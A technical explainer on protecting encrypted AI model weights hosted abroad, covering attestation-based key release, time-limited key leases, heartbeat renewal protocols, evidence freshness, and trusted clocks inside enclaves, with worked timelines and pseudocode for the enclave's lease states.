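# Time-limited key leases and periodic re-attestation for AI model weights hosted abroad

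## Background: encrypted weights on someone else's machines

A key lease is a time limit on the permission to decrypt and run an AI model. A company might use one to run a model it has trained in a data center that somebody else controls, often in another country. The company can encrypt the model before shipping the files, keep the key, and release it only to machines that pass a hardware-based check of the software they are running. Under a lease, the machines must pass this check again on a schedule. If they fail it or cannot reach the checker, they must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

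A key lease involves three parties. The developer trained the model and owns it. The host owns or physically controls the facility where the model runs, and the developer does not fully trust the host. The home key service is a server that the developer controls, located outside the host's country. It checks evidence from the remote machines and releases or withholds keys. Customers also send prompts to the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers customers' privacy as well as the developer's secrets, but a lease protects only the developer's secrets.

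The white paper's threat model assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the protected part of the machine, including the network and the storage that holds the encrypted files. The attacker could be a host that turns dishonest or a government that takes over the host by decree or by force. A government is harder to defend against because it can keep the machines for as long as it likes, can examine them in a laboratory, and has no contract to lose.

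Confidential computing, the family of techniques on which the arrangement rests, offers less protection than its name suggests. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote in their white paper, aims only to make attacks on a running program not "economically or logically viable". A state that wants a frontier model may find an attack worthwhile even if a cloud company would not. The white paper lists cold boot attacks, in which someone cuts the power and reads the data left in the memory chips, among the hardware's risks. If such an attack works, the attacker can copy the key or the weights on the first day of a lease and keep using the weights after it expires.

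### From encrypted file to running model

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the architecture (the order in which the computer combines them) and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. Encrypted weights on disk are useless without the key. But the computer has to multiply the actual values to produce an answer, so the decrypted weights must be in memory at some point.

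Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow to be practical. Cai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, timed it on language models of about a billion parameters. In one test, a query that took 6.8 seconds on an ordinary GPU, the type of chip that does most AI arithmetic, took 4,938.5 seconds (about 82 minutes) under homomorphic encryption.

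The practical substitute is an enclave, an isolated region of a machine whose memory the host should not be able to read. Here, the enclave is a whole virtual machine together with its GPU. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, which protects the data even if somebody has compromised the operating system. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the enclave. Getting the weights onto the GPU takes extra care. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the GPU can obtain the key. In another, the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, so unencrypted weights exist briefly in both the virtual machine and the GPU.

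The program inside the enclave is a generic loader that fetches, decrypts and runs whatever model it receives. The developer and the host can both read its code. It must not contain any keys, because anyone could extract them from the file. The developer needs proof that the host started this code and not an altered copy.

Without attestation, a host could run the workload unprotected and claim otherwise, or swap in a different program, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chipmaker's enclaves. Attestation provides proof of what the host is running, in a report signed by the enclave's hardware. According to Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, the report contains an identifier for the platform and measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of the firmware, bootloader, operating system and application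 code. The signing key is rooted in the hardware, and the processor's manufacturer vouches for it. The program can also add a small piece of arbitrary data to the report, and the signature covers that too.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that cloud customers often get assurance about the platform and its state at launch, but see little or nothing of the code that runs afterwards. A developer who wants to rely on a lease has to insist on measurements that cover the application, because the application enforces the expiry.

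With a signed report available, the key can travel. The designs in the white paper and the NIST draft differ in detail but share a sequence:

1. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. It obtains an attestation report with the public key in the free data field, so that one signature ties the key to the measured software.
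3. The host's network carries the report to the key service, which checks the signature (or has a separate attestation service do so) and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. If everything matches, the key service wraps the weight key, meaning that it encrypts the key so that only the private key inside the enclave can open it, and sends it back.
5. The enclave unwraps the weight key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

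The NIST prototype can add a layer to the fourth step by encrypting the weight key with a symmetric wrapping key, then encrypting the wrapping key with the enclave's public key. With or without this layer, the host carries every message but cannot read any of the keys.

The developer also has to choose where to run the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places. Running it in the host's own cloud is the most convenient, but whoever takes over the cloud provider, or the developer's account there, can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. Running it inside the enclave keeps the key in protected memory, and on their reading an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, effectively requires this for models that state-backed thieves would target. The third place is a machine that belongs to the developer. Leases need this option, because the developer could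 not refuse to renew a lease if the key service were sealed inside the host's building. The developer could perhaps go some way towards RAND's standard by running the key service in an enclave on its own machine. But a key service at home has to be reached over a public network, so the model's uptime depends on things like undersea cables.

### What a single release leaves open

The five steps include no way to revoke the weight key, so the enclave can use it for as long as it runs, which could be weeks. The enclave would keep running even if, during that time, a researcher published a flaw in the processor's firmware, a thief obtained the hardware keys that sign attestation reports, the developer canceled the contract, or soldiers entered the building.

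The usual remedies restrict access to the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that developers revoke a retired enclave's access to decryption, especially if they retired it over a security flaw, because an attacker could restart the flawed version and use it to get the weights. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt. Both measures block only future key requests, so they don't affect an enclave that already has its key.

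Some designs force a new check at every restart. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential virtual machines, creates a new sealing key at each boot, so the user has to attest and provision a rebooted or migrated machine again. But the host decides when to reboot, so it can avoid the check and keep the model by leaving the machine on.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network whose virtual machines attest again roughly every 72 minutes, on the reasoning that a check at boot goes stale. If verification fails, the network marks the machine offline, which keeps customers away from it but does not by itself remove a key from its memory. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) lists as future work the move from a single accepted attestation to an authorization "with explicit validity",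 and a lease is an authorization of that type.

### Leases, from file servers to hostile hosts

The lease comes from work on file caching. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it so that workstations could keep local copies of a server's files without ever reading an outdated one. The server hands out each copy with a lease, defined as a contract that grants certain rights over property until a set time has passed. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program under a ten-second lease. Five seconds later it can run the program again from its own copy without contacting the server, but after ten seconds it has to check with the server. If somebody tries to install a new version while leases are active, the server needs every leaseholder's approval before making the change. If a leaseholder has crashed or a network split has cut it off, the server waits for the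 lease to expire and then makes the change.

Expiry lets the server recover when it cannot reach a client. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the later Andrew file system, whose leases were effectively infinite. If an Andrew server lost contact with a client, it went ahead with updates anyway, and the client could use stale data until its next poll, up to ten minutes later. A weight key released once with no expiry is also an infinite lease, but its holder never polls the server.

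Short leases cost messages, though fewer than one might fear. Using a trace of file traffic from an experimental system called V, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease on an unshared file cuts the checking traffic to a tenth of what a check at every read would need, and that longer leases gain little more. They also made sure that the client's lease ends before the server's. If the server grants a term t_s, the client may rely only on

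t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

where m_prop is the time a message spends on the network, m_proc the time to process it at each end, and ε an allowance for disagreement between the two clocks. For a lease of several hours the message times hardly matter. The clocks do. Gray and Cheriton guarantee correct behavior only if no machine suffers certain "Byzantine" failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or deceptively, and a faulty clock is their main example: a client whose clock runs slow goes on using a lease that the server thinks has expired. In 1989 that was a rare malfunction. A hostile host would arrange it on purpose.

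In *T-LEASE*, Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021) adapt the lease to an attacker who runs the operating system and can reset the clock, change its speed, pause the program and delay its messages. They observe that when a lease mechanism fails among machines that trust each other, it usually causes a loss of service, but the failure can break security when the attacker controls the operating system.

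A hostile machine owner requires changes to the lease beyond the clock. Expired weights must be destroyed as well as taken out of use, because they are still what the developer wanted to protect, whereas an expired copy of a file is only out of date. Gray and Cheriton could rely on the workstation to enforce the lease, but here the attested program inside the enclave must do it, because the host cannot edit that program. The host can still make any lease run out by disconnecting the network or the power, so leases can protect secrecy but not uptime.

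### One day at one site

For model weights, a lease is permission to hold and use the weight key until a stated time, after which the holder must stop using the key and wipe it. A heartbeat is one round of repeated attestation, and if the home key service accepts it, the lease restarts. The lease length, T, is the time from an accepted heartbeat to expiry if no further heartbeat succeeds. The renewal interval, R, is the planned time between heartbeats and must be shorter than T. A developer may add a grace period, g, after expiry, during which the enclave can still do limited work, such as finishing answers it has begun. A lapse is expiry without renewal, whatever the cause.

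A hypothetical site has T = 6 hours, R = 2 hours and g = 30 minutes, values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Time | Event | Lease runs until |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Key service accepts the first attestation and releases the weight key | 06:00 |
| 02:00 | Heartbeat succeeds | 08:00 |
| 04:00 | Heartbeat succeeds | 10:00 |
| 04:40 | Site loses its international link | 10:00 |
| 06:00 | Heartbeat fails; enclave keeps retrying and goes on serving local customers | 10:00 |
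| 10:00 | Lease lapses; enclave turns away new requests | expired |
| 10:30 | Grace period ends; enclave wipes the key | expired |
| 13:15 | Link returns; enclave attests, receives the key again and loads the weights | 19:15 |
| 23:15 | Last of the day's two-hourly heartbeats succeeds | 05:15 next day |

The link was down for 8 hours 35 minutes, and customers lost 3 hours 15 minutes of service plus the time it takes to load the model. They would have lost more if the link had failed just before the 06:00 heartbeat, because the enclave would have had about four hours left on its lease instead of 5 hours 20 minutes. An outage shorter than T − R never causes a lapse, provided that the enclave renews as soon as the link is back. An outage between T − R and T may cause one, depending on when it starts.

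Now suppose the building is seized at 04:40. The developer hears of it and the key service refuses the 06:00 heartbeat, but the people who seized it can keep using the model until 10:00, and may get some further use during the grace period. In the worst case, when the seizure comes right after an accepted heartbeat, they have nearly T + g. The developer could also send an order to wipe the key at once, and an enclave program written to accept such orders would carry it out. But the order travels over the host's network, where the host can drop it, whereas the lease expires without any message having to arrive.

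### Refusing a key, ending its use, erasing the weights

People often use "cutting off" a remote model to refer to different acts that happen in different places and can fail separately. Refusing to issue a new key happens in the home country, and no host can prevent it. It stops any enclave that does not yet have the key, including one that has just restarted, but on its own it does not affect an enclave in the middle of a lease.

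Once an enclave holds a key, the software inside it has to end the key's use, which depends on the enclave's measure of time. The enclave needs the weight key only while it loads the model. Inference then runs on the decrypted weights, so the software must also stop serving the model, which would otherwise keep answering questions after the key was wiped.

Erasing the decrypted weights means overwriting them in the virtual machine's memory and on the GPUs. The encrypted file remains on the host's disks. A thief can store it until someone steals the key or breaks the cipher, a strategy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later".

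Cai and colleagues built a system that protects adapters, small add-on modules that give a language model specialist knowledge. The system handles ending access and erasing adapters separately. An adapter's owner can give a client access with an expiry time or revoke it with a signed message. Once access ends, the enclave rejects that client's requests but keeps the adapter in memory. To erase the adapters, a separate routine in the measured code overwrites them, the access rules and the working buffers with zeros. The enclave then produces a final attestation report with a revocation marker. If no valid report with the marker arrives, the owner has to assume that the cleanup did not finish.

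This design is only a partial model for leased weights. Its time limits apply to clients who send queries, not to the host. The main language model runs unprotected on an ordinary GPU, so the work does not test clearing a full-size model from GPU memory. The final report is also hard to rely on when the host is hostile or the link is down. The enclave may have erased everything on time, but a developer who has lost the connection gets no proof of it.

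## How a lease is issued and renewed

A lease starts with the same key release as any other deployment of encrypted weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of this key release for running safety tests on models whose owners want to keep them secret. Their published protocol omits replay prevention and key rotation, though they note that real deployments need such mechanisms. A lease depends heavily on replay prevention because it repeats the exchange every few hours over a network that the host controls.

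### The first release, message by message

Take the hypothetical site with a six-hour lease and a two-hour renewal interval. The enclave boots just before midnight, and its only secrets are the ones it makes for itself. The first lease takes six steps:

1. The enclave generates two key pairs. The transport key serves this one exchange, and the home key service will use its public half to encrypt the reply. The instance key lasts until the enclave shuts down and identifies this particular run of it. The enclave sends both public keys home and names the model it wants.
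2. The home key service sends back a challenge in the form of a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The enclave hashes the nonce, both public keys and the lease number into one short digest. It puts the digest in the free data field of the processor's attestation report, has each GPU sign a report over the same digest, and sends all the reports home.
4. The home key service recomputes the digest, verifies the signatures and compares the evidence with its policy.
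5. If the evidence passes, the home key service encrypts the weight key to the transport key. It also signs the terms of the lease, which include the digest, the lease number, the lease length T and the grace period g.
6. It saves a lease record containing the instance key, the identities of the chips, the measurements and firmware versions it accepted, the lease number and the expiry time.

The digest in the third step is

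d = H(n ‖ pk_transport ‖ pk_instance ‖ i)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, n the nonce, pk a public key, i the lease number, and ‖ means joining the values end to end. Leaving out any of these opens a gap. Without the nonce, the host could hand in an old report. Without the transport key, the home key service would know that the right program was running somewhere, but not that the program had sent the request. *Key Release*, an online guide to confidential computing, ranks key services by how much they check, and the second-highest rank has exactly this weakness: the service verifies the software but not the session, so somebody in the middle could redirect the secret.

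A GPU's signature on the digest proves that a genuine GPU received it, but the host could have passed the digest to a GPU in another room and connected the enclave to a modified one. The driver inside the enclave must therefore open an encrypted session with the GPU it is using and confirm that the same device produced the signature. The developer can rely on this check because the processor's measurements cover the driver.

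The policy check should cover individual machines as well as software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334 by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, warns against treating a manufacturer's approval as permission. Its example is a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same factory. For leased weights, the policy would list the individual processors and GPUs that the developer expects at the site. Otherwise the host could start the approved software on a laboratory machine and get a lease for that machine too. The host could still move a listed machine, because the list does not establish where the chips are.

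In an ordinary key release, the enclave has little need to check who is answering, because an impostor has no weight key to send. But an impostor could extend a lease by sending false permissions. The enclave's software must therefore contain the public key that verifies the home key service's signature, and the measurements must cover that public key. Otherwise, the host could substitute its own key and renew the lease forever.

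The enclave should count its lease from the moment it sent its evidence, so that every hour the host delays the reply comes off the lease. If it counted from the reply's arrival, the host could hold the reply for three days and still get a full six hours. An IETF example uses the same logic. The message gives the validity as a duration, and the recipient compares it with the time since it sent its own nonce. Counting this way also means that the enclave's lease ends slightly before the expiry in the home record, which is the order Gray and Cheriton wanted for file leases. The developer can then tell from the record the latest time at which a compliant enclave could still be serving.

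### One renewal and one refusal

At 02:00 the enclave requests a new nonce, makes a new transport key and produces new reports over a new digest with lease number 2. It signs the whole message with the instance key from midnight. The home key service finds the record, checks that the instance key and chips match it and that number 2 is the next one due, and runs the policy check again. It then signs a permission for another six hours, which extends the lease to 08:00. The model keeps answering customers throughout.

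Now suppose that at 03:00 the processor's manufacturer discloses a serious flaw in the site's firmware version, and the developer removes that version from the approved list. The 04:00 heartbeat contains the same measurements as the one at 02:00, but the home key service rejects it. The service sends back a signed refusal and closes the record, so no later heartbeat from this instance can succeed.

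The enclave stops as soon as it receives the refusal, but a host that wants to keep the model running will drop the message. The enclave then receives no reply, just as it would if a cable were cut, and keeps retrying and serving until 08:00. The refusal therefore takes effect between 04:00 and the end of the grace period at 08:30, and a hostile host can always choose the later time.

The host can get the model back by installing the fixed firmware and restarting. The enclave then has a new instance key, so it cannot renew the old lease and has to begin again with the first message.

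### The enclave's side

The measured program inside the enclave needs five states. In this pseudocode, now() is the enclave's own measure of elapsed time. A grant is valid if the home key service signed it, it matches the enclave's latest evidence, and its lease has not expired.

```
STARTING   make keys; get nonce; sent = now(); send evidence
             valid grant     -> load weights; expiry = sent + T
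                                go to SERVING
             otherwise       -> wait, then try again

SERVING    answer requests
             now() >= sent + R           -> go to RENEWING

RENEWING   keep answering requests
           get nonce; new = now(); send new evidence
             valid grant     -> sent = new; expiry = sent + T
                                go to SERVING
             signed refusal  -> go to LAPSED
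             now() >= expiry -> go to GRACE
             otherwise       -> wait, then try again

GRACE      finish open answers; turn away new requests
           keep trying to renew
             valid grant     -> sent = new; expiry = sent + T
                                go to SERVING
             signed refusal  -> go to LAPSED
             now() >= expiry + g         -> go to LAPSED

LAPSED     stop all work; wipe keys and weights
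           go to STARTING
```

The lease has already expired when the enclave enters GRACE, but the enclave does not destroy what it holds until it enters LAPSED. Wiping a large model from several GPUs is not simple.

The state machine has to be robust against a host that controls when the program runs. The host can pause the virtual machine, so a timer set for 08:00 might fire much later. The code that produces answers should therefore check the expiry itself, before each answer and preferably at intervals during a long one. These checks also enforce the expiry if a bug freezes the renewal loop. They depend on now() returning the correct time, which a host can interfere with in several ways.

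The enclave must also keep checking the time while it waits for a reply from the home key service. If it blocked until the reply arrived, the host could keep it in RENEWING indefinitely by sending nothing.

### What a renewal can deliver

In the simplest form of renewal, each heartbeat delivers a short signed message that extends the expiry time. The message contains no secrets, and renewal doesn't interrupt the service. The enclave keeps the weight key in memory for as long as it runs, so if a GPU fails during an outage, it can reload the weights from the encrypted file without outside approval. But the lease ends only if the program stops serving at expiry. If a bug or a slowed clock keeps it serving longer, the host can use the model until the machine fails, and can reload it after every GPU fault.

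A renewal can also replace a wrapping key. After loading the model, the enclave wipes the bare weight key and keeps only a copy encrypted with the wrapping key. To reload the model, it decrypts that copy with the wrapping key for the current period. Each heartbeat delivers a new wrapping key and a new encrypted copy, and the enclave deletes the old pair. If the lease lapses, the enclave also deletes the last wrapping key and must send a request to the home key service before it can reload. This reuses the extra layer of encryption in the NIST prototype.

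If the program deletes its keys on time but fails to stop serving, the host can keep using the weights without permission until a fault clears them from memory. If the program also fails to delete the last wrapping key, the host can continue as if it had a signed permission.

Rotating the wrapping key also protects less than it appears to, because the weight key stays the same. Anyone who obtains one wrapping key and the copy of the weight key encrypted under it can decrypt the weight key and keep it. Re-encrypting the model under a new weight key would not help, since the host can keep the old encrypted file.

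The strictest version requires the home key service every time the enclave loads the weights. The developer can split the weight key into two shares, one kept at the site and one at home, that are useless separately. For instance, the shares can be two random-looking strings that give the key when XORed (combined bit by bit). Alternatively, the enclave can derive the key from a local secret and a value that the home key service supplies. Either way, the enclave wipes the complete key and the home share or value as soon as it has loaded the weights. If the program then ignores the expiry, the host can still use the weights in memory, but the site cannot load them again without the home key service.

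| A renewal delivers | Key material at the site after loading | What a host gains if the program goes on serving after expiry | GPU fault during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permission | Weight key | Use of the model, with unlimited reloads | Enclave reloads by itself |
| New wrapping key | Current wrapping key and a wrapped copy | Use until the weights leave memory, plus reloads if the program also kept the wrapping key | Enclave reloads until the lease lapses |
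| Home share at each load | Local share only | Use until the weights leave memory | Model stays down until the link returns |

The enclave needs a key share only when it loads a model, and a model can stay loaded for weeks. During that time the home key service has no request to refuse, so the developer would still need signed permissions to enforce an expiry. The developer could instead have the enclave unload and reload the model every period, but that would depend on the same program to unload the model, and loading takes time. Schnabl and colleagues report that copying models into their enclave took up to two minutes, and their test model was a compressed one with eight billion parameters.

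The best argument for key shares is that they shorten the time the weight key spends in memory, where it is easier to steal than the weights themselves. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, while a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. The host already has the encrypted file, so an attack that leaks the key from a running enclave is enough to steal the model. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's power use, timing or radiation, are much better suited to extracting 32 bytes than a terabyte. Under a signed permission, the key is in memory for the whole lease, whereas with key shares it is there only during loading. A wrapping key gives intermediate protection, but almost none if the host has a copy of the wrapped key on its disks.

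None of the three variants helps if an attacker can run their own code inside the enclave. The attacker can read the decrypted weights and send out a copy, which will still work after the lease expires.

### Dating the evidence

The home key service must verify that evidence is recent, or a host could record a good report in January and submit it in June. The IETF describes three ways to check how recent evidence is.

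The home key service records when it sends a nonce and accepts the evidence only if the reply arrives within a set limit, such as one minute. The enclave needs no clock for this. The method requires an extra round trip, and the service must keep track of every outstanding nonce. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for machines that request certificates, describes nonces as the common method in current attestation technology.

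A timestamp avoids the round trip. The enclave includes the time in its signed evidence, and the home key service compares it with its own clock. But the IETF points out that many enclaves can read only a clock outside the protected environment, which they cannot trust. A host that controls that clock could set it forward, collect reports dated for the next three heartbeats, then break into the enclave and submit the reports on schedule. If the enclave has a tamper-proof clock that nobody has synchronized, one exchange with a nonce can establish how far it differs from the key service's clock, and timestamps are enough from then on.

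An epoch identifier is a value that a distributor broadcasts at intervals for any number of machines to include in their evidence. A developer with thousands of enclaves could send out a new identifier every ten minutes instead of tracking a nonce for each one. The verifier accepts the latest identifier and perhaps a few earlier ones, to allow for network delays, so evidence might be as old as the oldest identifier it accepts.

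The IETF warns that an attacker who delays epoch identifiers can make a verifier accept old evidence as fresh, and that detecting dropped or reordered messages does not prevent this. The attack works on a verifier that receives its identifiers from elsewhere, but not on a home key service that issues them itself and so always has the current one. The host can delay only the enclave's copy, which makes the enclave's evidence look older than it is and brings the lease closer to lapsing.

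Nonces work well for leases, because the home key service already has to answer each enclave individually and one more round trip every two hours adds very little overhead. Epoch identifiers would make sense for a very large fleet, and timestamps would make sense only for enclaves with a clock that the host can't change.

### Why the same measurement proves less an hour later

A nonce proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the facts in the report may be much older. The IETF gives the example of a device that records values at boot and stores them until it has a network connection and receives a nonce to include when it signs them.

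Launch measurements, by design, do not detect changes made after a machine starts. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on AMD's SEV-SNP, the hardware hashes the virtual machine's pages while the hypervisor installs them, before the machine starts. A report at 02:00 therefore contains the same hash as the report at midnight. Suppose that at 00:20 an attacker uses a malicious prompt to trigger a bug in the program that serves the model, and takes over that program. The 02:00 report would still match the approved list, because the hash covers only the pages as they were at launch.

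Huang and colleagues try to close this gap. They observe that attacks on a program's memory begin with an input the user did not intend, so their system keeps a running hash of everything that enters the protected program from outside. A separate component with higher privileges inside the enclave maintains the hash, so a hijacked program cannot rewrite it. The user then computes the hash that the intended inputs should have produced and compares the two. The slowdown was small in most of their tests. Training a small GPT-2 language model took 0.47 percent longer, and running two older image-recognition networks took between 0.53 and 18.3 percent longer.

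However, the verifier has to know every input, and Huang and colleagues limit the current version to programs that meet this condition. A leased model answers prompts from many customers, so the home key service would need a copy of every prompt, in the right order, to compute the expected hash. The developer would then receive all the customers' prompts, and the arrangement would stop working whenever the link was down.

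Keylime, an open-source attestation tool for Linux machines, monitors a running system with less overhead. Every few seconds, its verifier polls each machine for a fresh signed report from the TPM (a security chip that stores measurements) and a log of the files the system has loaded or executed. If an unapproved program appears in the log, the verifier marks the machine as failed and can notify others to stop trusting it. Keylime can therefore detect a new program started an hour after boot, which a repeated launch measurement cannot. It would still miss an attack that corrupts an approved program's memory, because the program's file does not change.

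The developer can combine frequent polling with a long lease. It could poll every few seconds while the link is up and let the enclave keep running for six hours when the link is down. Polling helps the developer detect problems sooner, but a hostile host can still keep the model running until the lease runs out.

### What a passed heartbeat adds

A heartbeat with an unchanged launch measurement does establish some things that the first attestation could not:

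- The enclave is alive. Something that can use the instance key answered a challenge that did not exist before.
- It is the same run of the enclave. A restarted enclave would have a different instance key, so the home key service learns of every restart. *Key Release* treats this separately from session binding, which ties a request to an attested program but does not distinguish one launch of that program from another.
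- The platform meets today's standards. The home key service compares the firmware versions and certificates with lists that may have changed since the last heartbeat.
- The developer had a chance to refuse. It can withhold a renewal for reasons that no hardware report contains, such as an unpaid bill, a new export rule or news of soldiers at the gate.

The last two matter most for a lease. The IETF counts evidence as properly fresh only if the verifier has also judged it against the latest policy and reference values. The machine refused at 04:00 had not changed since its previous heartbeat, but the developer had learned something new in that time.

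*Bellerophon*, by Jegan, Cecchetti and Swift, designs a system that works without contacting a verifier, and describes the benefits and drawbacks of that contact. Contact allows fresh secrets at every launch, so a key stolen later does not expose earlier messages. It can also reveal a machine that has gone back to old firmware or old keys, and it lets the manufacturer fail any machine it knows is compromised. But somebody has to run a complex service that is always available, and the delay burdens programs that start often and run briefly. In the paper's measurements, attestation over a link with a 10-millisecond delay makes cloud functions take 40 to 400 percent longer to start.

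Their alternative puts the secrets inside an encrypted program that only a genuine, correctly initialized enclave can open. In their test, it cut the startup delay by 94 percent for a 40-megabyte program. That is attractive for short cloud functions, but for leased weights it would remove the developer's chance to refuse, and saving a few milliseconds hardly matters for a heartbeat that happens every two hours. The need for an always-available service is a more serious objection, because if the home key service failed, every site in the world would have only four to six hours before its lease expired.

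The IETF notes that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a verifier can only narrow the gap between the evidence and later events to one it is willing to accept.

A host that has extracted the hardware's signing keys can forge evidence for any software it likes and pass every heartbeat.

### Silence as a sign of attack

Extracting those keys may mean taking a machine apart, and some earlier protocols use heartbeats to detect that. In *DARPA* (2016), Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues designed one for networks of small devices in factories and offices. The name stands for "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks" and is unrelated to the US defense agency. They assume that an attacker must disconnect a device or switch it off for some minimum time, T_cap, to open its chip. If each device proves its presence more than once every T_cap, a captured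 device will miss at least one heartbeat.

Each device broadcasts a signed and timestamped message at a fixed interval, t_hb, and logs the messages it receives from all the others. The network's operator collects the logs later and looks for gaps. A device can be away unnoticed for at most

t_hb + 2·δ + t_tx

where δ is the largest disagreement between two devices' clocks and t_tx the longest time that a message needs to cross the network. The operator has to choose t_hb so that this sum stays below T_cap.

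The guarantee assumes that at least one device in the network escapes capture and that the network stays connected. Ibrahim and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks on a running device. They found that an ordinary reliable clock was not enough if the attacker could infect the other devices with malware, which could turn back their clocks and make a late heartbeat look punctual. They therefore use a clock that no software can change. In simulations with slow radio links, a round of heartbeats among 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds. Lost messages and broken devices cause false alarms, which Ibrahim and colleagues accept to avoid missing an attack.

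*SCAPI* (Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues, 2017) presents another protocol for detecting both software and physical attacks. A preprint from the same team, *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017), describes a version called SCAP, in which the heartbeat is a secret key. One device, the leader, issues a new key every period. To get the next key from a neighbor, a device must prove that it holds the current one. A device that is offline for a whole period misses a key and can never catch up. It is then shut out of the network, because the others encrypt all their messages with the newest key.

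The period must be at most half the time the quickest physical attack takes, because a device holds up to two keys at a time, the current one and the next. An attacker who could open the device in less than two periods might find a key that still worked and use it to stay in the network.

SCAP needs far fewer messages than the 2016 protocol because each device passes one key along and does not have to receive messages from every other device. In Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's simulations, a new key reached 500,000 devices in under 2.3 seconds when the network had a fixed tree structure. The protocol worked less well when devices moved. With settings meant to detect any attack longer than ten minutes, a network of 60 randomly moving devices ran for 2.4 days on average before it shut out a healthy device. A denser network, which could cover at most 43 percent of the area, ran for 65 days. The usual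 cause was a single device moving out of range of all the others.

Leases can also require a device to hold the last secret before it obtains the next, and the instance key is one way to apply this rule. The rule detects shutdowns sooner in a data center, because an enclave keeps its instance key in memory and loses it when the power goes off, so even a brief shutdown shows up at the next heartbeat. The small devices keep their secrets in permanent storage, so only a long absence is suspicious. For enclaves, the length of the silence matters only in attacks that disconnect the machine but leave it running. With two-hour heartbeats, SCAP's rule would cover attacks that take four hours or more. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that attacks that open the chip take several hours to several weeks, and that side-channel attacks take from a few minutes to a day.

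SCAP changes its key so that new messages stay protected after an old key has leaked. Model weights stay the same from one period to the next, so changing the keys does not affect a thief who has already copied them.

The biggest difference is who has the hardware first. In SCAP, a trusted operator prepares every device before deployment, and the attacker arrives later. A host abroad may own the machines from the day of delivery. The host could open a server, fit a probe to the memory and close the server before the enclave first boots, without causing a missed heartbeat.

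The developer also cannot treat a missed heartbeat as harshly as SCAP does, because permanently shutting out the site would mean that any cable fault or maintenance restart could end the contract. A lease lets the site return after a full new attestation, but a hostile host could exploit this by disconnecting a server, working on it for two days and blaming the cable. To make this harder, the developer could compare each gap with independent outage reports and require an inspection before issuing a new lease to a machine whose absence is unexplained.

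## Who keeps the clock

The program inside the enclave stops serving when now() passes the expiry time. The host cannot change this check without altering the measurement, but the time comes from a machine the host runs. The host's hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, also decides when the enclave gets processor time.

An enclave cannot check its lease while it is paused. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, note that when an interrupted enclave resumes, it cannot determine how long it was interrupted. For example, a host could pause an enclave at 05:59, a minute before its lease ends, and resume it at noon. If the enclave's clock also stopped, it will serve customers for another minute, and the host can repeat the process.

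A lease needs protection against slow clocks much more than fast ones. A slow clock lets the host keep using the model after the lease should have expired, while a fast clock ends the lease early, which the host could do anyway by shutting down the machine. Much of the research on trusted time is about auctions, databases and timestamped records, where both errors do damage, so its methods don't always suit a lease.

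### Where an enclave can get the time

A lease is a duration, so the enclave has to count hours but doesn't need to know the date. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, criticizes several protected clocks for lacking a secure way to synchronize with network time, but that matters little for a lease.

| Time source | What the host can do to it | Works while the link is down |
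|---|---|---|
| System time supplied by the hypervisor | Set it to any value | Yes, but the host controls it |
| Ordinary time-stamp counter | Reset it or change its speed while the enclave is not running | Yes, with the same weakness |
| AMD Secure TSC or Intel TDX's virtual counter | Nothing through the hypervisor, except pause the enclave after it reads the time | Yes |
| TPM clock | Delay the readings, or configure the clock to run slow | Yes |
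| Network time | Delay or drop the replies | No |

The time-stamp counter (TSC) is a processor register that goes up at a constant rate. Programs can read it within nanoseconds, but privileged software can overwrite it, and a hypervisor can give each virtual machine its own offset and rate.

AMD's Secure TSC prevents the hypervisor from changing the offset and scaling factor of a virtual machine's time counter. It keeps both in the virtual machine's protected state and fixes the counter's frequency at launch, according to the slides for *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023). Linux can then use this counter instead of the clock that the hypervisor supplies. Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has a virtual counter with a similar purpose. If the hypervisor shifts that counter while the virtual machine is stopped, the processor detects the change and raises an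 error when the machine tries to resume, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025).

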